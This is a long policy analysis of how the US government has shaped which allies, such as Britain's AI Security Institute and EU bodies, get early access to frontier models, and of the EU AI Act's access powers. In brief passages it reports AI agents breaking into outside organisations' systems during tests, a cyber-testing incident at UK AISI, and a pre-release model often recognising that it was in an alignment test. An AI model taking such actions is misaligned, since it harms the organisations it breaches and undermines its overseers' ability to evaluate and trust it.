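The White House's answer is probably right about the law on GPT-5.6, since no published document required OpenAI to wait. Just Security adds that the administration would need an existing or new statute to lawfully create a mandatory system, and that courts would soon stop any attempt without one.

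Ten days after the president signed a disclaimer about licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. The licence was for foreign users only, but in practice nobody could use the models until the department relented.

OpenAI received its request within two weeks of that order. In July, Kessler, the official who runs export controls, explicitly linked requests to orders. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied on the record that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. That is difficult to reconcile with the view that companies are free to decide. They can refuse, but they have seen that the government may then restrict distribution of their newest product.

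Still, the present arrangement is less orderly than a normal licensing system, which has published criteria, deadlines and some way to appeal. As far as the public can see, developers have none of these. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the arrangement a "shadow AI policy" that works company by company.

This makes it easier for officials to favour one company over another, so a foreign institute's access could depend on how well its supplier gets on with the White House. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and it reportedly had no plans in June to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and the request to OpenAI shows that they also worried about a company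 they were on better terms with.

Some critics accept government control and object mainly to how officials used the power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The evidence supports this, since the order came from a dispute about one model's safeguards and Americans lost access along with everyone else. But this offers allied governments little reassurance, because Commerce cut off their institutes even though it had no dispute with them.

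A formal licensing system might suit those governments better. They could ask for the kind of exemption that close allies often get under ordinary export rules, and they would know when the US government had refused one. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. Its proposal is meant to protect Americans from their own president, but disclosure would also let a foreign institute find out whether the developer or the US government had kept a model from it.

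## What happened when Washington asked developers to hold models back from Britain?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute. By mid-October the administration had reportedly dropped the request, and UK AISI tested Anthropic's next Mythos model before its release in November. Most public information about the request comes from anonymous officials.

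### A release for American organisations only

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, went only to vetted users. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to admit more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes two routes to access, one for defensive security professionals and the other through a life sciences programme that Anthropic said it had developed with the US government.

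UK AISI did not get the model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it while giving access to similar American organisations, which prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend, according to ITPro. This seems to be the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute since the two began working together regularly. ITPro and Jones both call it the first time overall, but Politico reported in 2024 that the company had launched Claude 3 without British testing.

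UK AISI's lack of early access mattered because the institute is best known for cyber testing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) credits Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. The evaluation group METR did have early access, for 10 business days and with the model's reasoning visible, to help it judge how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic therefore had time for at least one outside team before launch, although a second team would have taken up more of its engineers' time. METR's work was no substitute for a British cyber evaluation, because it covered a different subject and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

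British officials said little in public. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". According to eWeek, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute.

OpenAI was still cooperating. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its launch on 3 September, according to Jones, who does not make clear whether testing began beforehand. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as "critical", so British testers could evidently still get access to a dangerous model.

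### What the White House asked for

Politico reported the request on Thursday 24 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. President Trump and Prime Minister Burnham had met at the United Nations two days before the report, but there is no public sign that they discussed the request.

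*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior administration official told Politico the US should review developers' models first "because they're American companies", and that the administration had already applied this policy to each new frontier model. According to the same official, the White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

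Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the same security aim, but it relays the original report and does not independently confirm it. On 25 September, a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Both companies refused to comment and the White House did not respond, according to Stan. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The evidence that officials made a request is fairly good, because sources in two governments agree, but the evidence for their reasons comes from one anonymous American.

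The security argument makes some sense, but it is a weak reason to withhold models from UK AISI in particular. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American government systems, and a head start gives US agencies time to repair them. UK AISI, however, measures hacking skill on simulated networks that it builds itself, so it does not need to search American software. A leak or an accident is possible, as the institute's July incident showed, but a US review of the model would not make a British laboratory safer.

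Fable 5.1 had also been on general sale since 1 September. According to Anthropic's system card, customers at every level of access could use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Criminals could therefore already buy part of the capability that worried the White House, but British testers did not have the version they needed to measure it properly.

The claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with earlier cases. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. Perhaps US agencies had always tested first and finished early enough for Britain to follow. If so, officials had previously applied the policy in a way that gave British testers some time before release, which they did not get with Mythos 5.1.

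It is unclear which other models the request affected. Kelly connected it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. That second refusal is much less certain than the first. The companies launched all three models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so a request to wait could have mattered only if officials made it before the launch. Stan's account of the same Politico report names only Mythos 5.1 as a model that Anthropic withheld.

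### Why did Anthropic hold Mythos 5.1 back?

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Nobody has published the date of the request, and Anthropic was already withholding the model on 1 September. If officials asked before then, the company was probably complying, which fits its statement that it was coordinating wider access with the US government. But Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos 5 on 30 June, so it may just have been continuing an arrangement from the summer's export controls.

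Another possible reason is the July accident at UK AISI, which involved Mythos 5. In the new model's system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. UK AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests, and a cautious developer might have preferred to wait.

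No public source gives the incident as the reason for the withholding, though, and the pause did not stop UK AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra in September. Relations between Anthropic and the institute also seem to have survived. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report on the institute's website. US government involvement is the better-supported explanation, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

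### How a 30-day wait uses up the time for testing

Officials reportedly asked the companies to wait before giving Britain access to their models. This would be milder than a request to refuse access only if the wait ended before the companies released the models.

The US voluntary framework gives American agencies up to 30 days of early access. Public accounts of the September request do not include a number, but 30 days is a reasonable figure for an example. Suppose a developer gives a finished model to US officials on day 1 and releases it on day 31, as soon as their review ends. If UK AISI has to wait for that review to end, it gets no access before release.

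The table compares this with three alternatives. It uses calendar days and assumes that a full British evaluation takes four weeks, in line with the EU's code of practice.

| Arrangement | US testing | British testing before release | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain waits, release follows at once | Days 1–30 | None | Day 31 |
| Both test in parallel | Days 1–30 | Days 1–30 | Day 31 |
| Britain starts ten days later | Days 1–30 | Days 11–30 | Day 31 |
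| Britain waits, developer delays release | Days 1–30 | Days 31–58 | Day 59 |

Delaying the release gives both governments enough time but harms the developer. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 84 days, and replaced that with Mythos 5.2 after another 69. A four-week delay would take up a third of the first model's time as the company's newest, and about two-fifths of the second's. If Germany wanted its own four weeks after Britain's, the release would slip to day 87, when the company might well have a successor ready. A developer is unlikely to agree to this voluntarily while its competitors keep launching.

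Parallel testing adds no time, however many institutes take part. The developer's engineers have to support several teams in the same month, which is hard just before a launch, but Anthropic and OpenAI managed it for the joint British and American tests of 2024.

The US government would lose its head start, though a staggered start would preserve some of it. With a ten-day delay, Britain would still have about 14 business days, more than METR had with Mythos 5.1. Neither ten days nor 30 is long enough to repair the flaws a new model finds in government networks. If the White House really meant to wait until US systems were secure, Britain could be waiting for many months.

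American reviews may also finish early. GPT-5.6's restricted launch lasted 13 days. If US officials needed only that long and the developer still released the model on day 31, a tester who had waited for them would have 17 days. Britain would then depend on the Americans working quickly and on the developer not bringing the launch forward.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the British government early access "without running afoul" of the administration, as Reuters put it in a story carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, described the original decision as one to "block" British testing, a stronger measure than the request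 to wait that Politico had reported.

The British government confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had worked closely with the United States to keep that access. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a recent AI summit involving King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together.

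Narayan was more careful when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the arrangement would last. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan reported. The remark was unusually frank for a minister announcing a diplomatic success, but it was justified, because one White House office had apparently been able to interrupt an arrangement that Britain had spent three years building.

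Neither government has published any terms. They may have signed an agreement, or a US official may have told the companies that the request no longer applied. It is unclear whether American agencies still test first, how many days Britain can expect, and whether the new position covers models that developers release only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The administration could have dropped the review requirement completely or agreed to finish its reviews sooner, and Narayan's statement is compatible with both.

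The reports of the reversal mention only Britain. Nothing in them suggests that a developer may now give an unreleased model to Germany's institute without asking Washington. Even for Britain, the change only removes an American objection, so Anthropic or OpenAI can still decline to submit a model for its own reasons.

### What Britain has tested since

The best evidence that access resumed is UK AISI's testing of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, four weeks after Narayan's speech. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on this testing among the alignment results in the model's system card. The institute's December study of AI monitoring confirms that the institute had a pre-release version. In 96 per cent of cases, that version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

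It is less clear whether UK AISI could run its full set of cyber tests on Mythos 5.2 before the launch. Access for those tests would be a better test of the reversal, because the White House's stated concern was the security of computer systems. An administration could accept foreigners studying whether a model behaves honestly and still object to their measuring how well it breaks into networks.

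UK AISI published the results of cyber testing on GPT-6.2 Astra after the model's release and does not appear to have said when the tests took place.

There is also no public account of UK AISI receiving Mythos 5.1 later. By November a stronger model had replaced it, so a late evaluation would have been useful mainly for tracking how fast capabilities were growing.

### Is "veto" the right word?

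"Veto" is a reasonable description of what happened with Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic withheld the model because officials asked it to. The word fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI received the same request but there is no public evidence that it kept any particular model from Britain as a result.

Until the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic chose which companies and government agencies got their models early, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could have the new models, although the administration would object that nobody had to comply.

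The companies' behaviour in the summer also suggests that refusing was difficult. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Sam Altman nevertheless told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted by Axios. OpenAI's executives said at the time that the voluntary framework in the president's executive order did not yet exist. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* concluded that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

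Both companies also knew what could follow a refusal, since the June order had reportedly come after Anthropic turned down a request.

A delay that lasts until launch day prevents Britain from testing safeguards before the public can attack them, just as a refusal would. It is still fair to point out that the White House asked only for a delay.

The veto was also politically weak, at least against Britain, a close ally with the best-funded institute in the world. Narayan, a British minister, got it lifted within weeks of its becoming public. But he did so by lobbying the US government, which would have made little sense if the decision had really belonged to the companies.

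## What access have other US allies obtained?

Apart from Britain's institute, the EU's institutions appear to be the only allied authorities that have confirmed receiving restricted American models in 2026. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by 1 July, and ENISA had Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September. France and India asked for wider access at the G7 summit in June, but there is no public record of either government receiving a restricted model. It is unclear what Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia asked for.

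### The carve-out Washington refused

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for a "carve-out" for British nationals and companies. A Trump administration official said exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to The New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). The official said the US was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere.

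This was a fair answer to Starmer's request. If the right prompts could get past Fable 5's safeguards, they would work as well in Britain as in China, and a national exemption would have covered millions of people. The same answer would have been a poor response to a request for access for a few dozen government testers, but no such request has been reported. Later that month, the Commerce Department did make exceptions for selected American organisations and their foreign employees.

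### "Trusted partners"

Other delegations looked for a way round the ban. At the opening dinner, several delegates discussed a possible scheme with American officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that would have given a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a diplomat cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

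If France itself became a trusted partner, its safety institute could presumably ask for a model to test, which it could not do if only French banks and power companies qualified.

Allies mostly argued to Washington that using better models would let them build stronger cyber defences against rivals, above all China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes this argument as "pitched in Washington’s own language". The EU came closest to asking for testing access, since Rose and colleagues report that it wanted Mythos in order to study the model's implications.

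French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, planned to push for European access to the leading models, according to a diplomat quoted in Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned separate meetings with executives from OpenAI and Meta.

Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, attended the G7 summit as a guest and called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, DW reported. He spoke in a session called "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of AI", according to the *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, 2026). The session's title suggests that the organisers were thinking more about the spread of AI than about government testing.

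The White House did not publicly accept or reject the trusted partners idea. An official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

### What the leaders and company heads said

On 17 June the leaders had lunch with eleven technology executives, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They talked for more than two hours but largely avoided the ban. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said afterwards that "it wasn’t addressed head-on", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

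Amodei and Hassabis both proposed international cooperation led by the United States. Amodei wanted this to include "structured access" to frontier models and a chip trade that excludes China, according to people who knew about the discussion (Nicol-Schwarz, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the US could lead such a coalition.

OpenAI's Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards, developed under US leadership, would be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models, as Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported.

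Mensch was wary of this, warning that American companies could become unassailable abroad by owning the standards and enforcing them. He has a commercial reason to worry, since Mistral competes with these companies. But allied governments have reason to worry too, because a country could help write a testing standard and still have to rely on someone else's finding that a model had met it.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen avoided a confrontation at the lunch. She said it was in the interest of both the EU and the United States for Europeans to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron was blunter, warning of the risk of "non-cooperation between democracies", Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

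The leaders agreed to very little on access. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. Sharing information could help a country that has no model of its own to examine, if another member tells it what to prepare for. But the leaders did not promise anyone access to a model, and *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments either.

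The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto judged the summit's digital commitments more favorably, arguing that their substance more than made up for their small number. The passage on frontier models doesn't seem to support that judgment, though it may hold for digital policy as a whole.

Macron also announced a platform for democracies to define standards for frontier models, and G7 ministers were due to work on it in September. That same month, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from Britain, a G7 member.

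### From Evian to Ankara

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, before anyone had announced a trusted partners scheme. Allied governments that wanted Mythos 5 still had to wait, and Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, DW reported.

On 1 July a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing. The EU was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Regnier also said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" in its wider technology talks with Washington, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

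NATO's leaders met in Ankara a week later, on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), a preview that draws on Politico's reporting, said that many European members wanted access to Mythos but that the topic was barely on the official agenda. In the same article, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt.

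There is no public sign that the summit changed any ally's access. NATO might be a natural place to share test results, since its members already exchange secret information and a model that can break into military networks threatens all of them. Sharing the model itself would be much harder, because neither a developer nor the White House is likely to want 32 member governments handling a version without safeguards.

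Stanciuc also reports that "only a few countries, including the UK" could initially run evaluations of Mythos, but doesn't name the others. Politico found no other European country with access that spring, so the others may be outside Europe or may have got access later. Identifying them would provide some of the most useful evidence on how allies get to test a model.

### An alliance for chips, not models

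While allies were seeking access to models, the US government was asking them to join *Pax Silica*, an alliance to secure AI supply chains, including chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain joined early, and India followed before the summer.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still in force, so the EU was promising to cooperate on the AI supply chain while its officials were barred from two of the most capable models. Brookings argued that the ban undermined the alliance because the US could hardly persuade partners to build on American AI while refusing them the best models.

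Governments had practical reasons to sign anyway. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain if governments built around American models, but the EU was following much the same course, joining the alliance while planning its own large computing centres.

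France was one of the loudest critics of Pax Silica, reportedly calling it an attempt to "colonize Europe" (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). Tao's article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which has an obvious interest in publicizing European complaints about Washington, though it took this one from Euronews.

The dispute resumed in November, when the US wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, risks to their freedom to regulate and the term "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

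On 15 November ten governments signed the new text, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Neither Canada nor any EU country was among them. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign that week, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. It is unclear whether they did.

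Signing the declaration gave governments no known right to access a model. They proposed five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and supply chains, and took on no treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). They also agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including software and know-how, from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. Those technologies could plausibly include frontier models, in which case the US government could cite the declaration to justify restricting access to a model as easily as an ally could cite it to argue for sharing one.

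European governments also had a text they liked better, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, five days before the signing in San Francisco. Its signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. This supports the case for testing by several governments, but states had accepted a similar principle at Bletchley Park in 2023 without settling who would get access to the models.

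### Seven cases compared

The table covers publicly recorded requests and outcomes up to early December 2026. "Unknown" means there is no public account, not that a government asked and was refused.

| Government | What it requested | From whom | Testing or use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | European access to leading models, through trusted partners (June) | US government and Anthropic; talks planned with OpenAI and Meta | Mainly use | No scheme announced; access to restricted models unknown |
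| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada | Unknown; accepted US leadership of a coalition (17 June) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| India | "Broad and inclusive" access to US models (17 June) | Leaders at the G7 session | Apparently use | Fable 5 back on general sale (1 July); access to restricted models unknown |
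| EU institutions | Mythos, through Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Mainly use, with some interest in studying the model | GPT-5.5-Cyber by 1 July; Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September; not Mythos 5.1 |

Some allies may have access that is not publicly known. An Australian cyber agency or a Japanese ministry could be an unnamed member of Glasswing, which Anthropic planned to expand by 150 organisations. Japan and Canada, as G7 members, may also have joined the talks with Lutnick, since the diplomats who described the talks did not say which delegations took part.

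It is also unclear whether companies generally got access before their governments, as Deutsche Telekom apparently did in Germany. According to Rose and colleagues, no European bank had Mythos by mid-June, so at that point Europe's banks had no more access than its public authorities.

### What might explain who gets access?

Earlier contact with the developer is the explanation that best fits the known cases of access. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for years before it tested Mythos. In June, Anthropic was already preparing to give ENISA access, which became public about three months later. But Germany's BSI had been talking to Anthropic since April and has no known access, so contact alone is not enough.

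Intelligence ties only partly explain which allies have obtained access. Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group led by the United States, but the US government refused Starmer's carve-out, and neither Canada nor Australia has publicly confirmed access to a restricted model. ENISA, which is not an intelligence agency, got Mythos 5. Close ties may matter more for access to models without safeguards, which ENISA is not known to have received, but Britain is the only clear example.

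Britain's skill at testing models surely helps it get access, but UK AISI gained that skill partly by testing models that other institutes could not get, so the two are hard to separate. There is also no sign that Anthropic chose ENISA for its ability to evaluate models.

Supporting US policy has not reliably brought access either. Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and Britain had all joined Pax Silica before the June order, which cut them off along with everyone else. New India Abroad reported that the US government wanted its partners to support a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and resist "burdensome regulations". Yet the EU received Mythos 5 after publicly refusing to negotiate over its laws. France's hostility to Pax Silica may have hurt its chances, but Germany joined in June and has no known access either.

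The effect of investment on access is harder to judge, because there is no public account of a government getting a model in return for money. A promise of access would probably be part of a larger trade or technology deal, and neither side would have much reason to publish it. The United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica early, but in July Omran Sharaf, one of its assistant foreign ministers, was still telling Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should have a part in controlling these models.

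Nine cases, including Britain and Germany, are too few to show which of these five factors matters, since even simple yes-or-no factors could combine in 32 ways. Only two of the nine have confirmed access to a Mythos model, and the terms differ. Britain tests models before release, while ENISA received one three months after its launch, mainly for cyber defence. Other governments may have access that isn't public, which makes the comparison less reliable.

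Britain had close intelligence ties, the most experienced testers, an existing relationship with Anthropic and a place in Pax Silica. It still lost access in June and did not receive Mythos 5.1 in September, so even together these advantages do not guarantee access.

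## Can the European Union require access by law?

The European Union can require a developer to give it access to an AI model that is on the European market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand this access under the AI Act and fine a developer that refuses. Lawyers disagree about whether it can demand access before a model is released, and it probably has no power over a model that a developer offers only to Americans. National institutes such as DE-AISI have none of these powers.

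### What the Commission can demand

According to Orrick (2024), the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the other rules. The rules for general-purpose models are strictest for those with *systemic risk*, whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and today's frontier models are well above that. Developers have had to follow the rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

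The Commission can ask for the records that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. For a model with systemic risk, those records include the results of the developer's own tests.

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. The Commission can then request access through an API (the connection that lets software send questions to a model) or through other technical means, "including source code". The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The EU has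 amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to this article.

It was unclear how deep that access could go until July, when the European Commission adopted detailed rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers do. Britain negotiated a similar promise about logs, but the companies refused to give it the weights.

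The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed a copy of the weights when most tests work just as well on the developer's servers.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply can be fined. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

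Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can order interim measures sooner, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests asked how developers protect their models, whether they allow independent outside testing,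 and how they monitor models after release.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during tests. One OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) describes these requests in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not independently verified the Euronews report. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have grounds to evaluate the models.

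As of early December, there was no public record of the Commission demanding access to a model, requesting that a developer withdraw one, or imposing a fine under these rules. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned its strongest power in September, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

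The EU's known access to restricted models came from negotiation. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting the model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask again (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). By 1 June Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg Government reported. The approaching powers may have helped, but Anthropic agreed two months before the Commission had any power to compel it.

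The AI Office also has few people to test models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI has more than 250 across all its work. Even with full access to a model, the AI Office would probably need outside help to test it as thoroughly as UK AISI does.

### Can it reach a model that is still in testing?

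The October investigation raises this question because the break-ins happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape at that stage.

The Act's central concept is *placing on the market*, which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Making available, as defined in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot can count.

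Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose AI model, but on a plain reading that power doesn't cover unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. The press article *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) goes further, reporting that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus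 on how the powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the AI Act as product legislation, which makes it awkward to apply to something that is not yet a product.

The sceptics have the better argument from the wording. The Commission's view is easiest to defend if it means that a developer, once it releases a model, must answer for how it handled the risks from pre-training onward. On that reading, the AI Office could investigate a dangerous test only months later, once the model was on sale. That might improve the company's behaviour next time, but it would not help anyone repair the safeguards before launch.

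The Commission has a stronger case for access to some unreleased models. Developers often build several versions of a model from one pre-training run. If a model's lifecycle begins with that run, an unreleased upgrade may legally be part of a model that Europeans already use, and the AI Office could ask to see it.

The Commission could also point to its power to order interim measures, and argue that a power to keep a model off the market makes little sense if it can act only once the model is there. But an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the Act withholds, and the Commission would first need evidence of an infringement. No court is known to have ruled on either argument.

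Some duties clearly start before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that a model will meet them. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. This slightly supports the Commission's argument, because the Act apparently requires developers to report models that don't yet fit its own definition. But the AI Office learns from the notice only that a powerful model is coming, not what the model can do, such as whether it can hack into a power station.

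### What the Code of Practice adds

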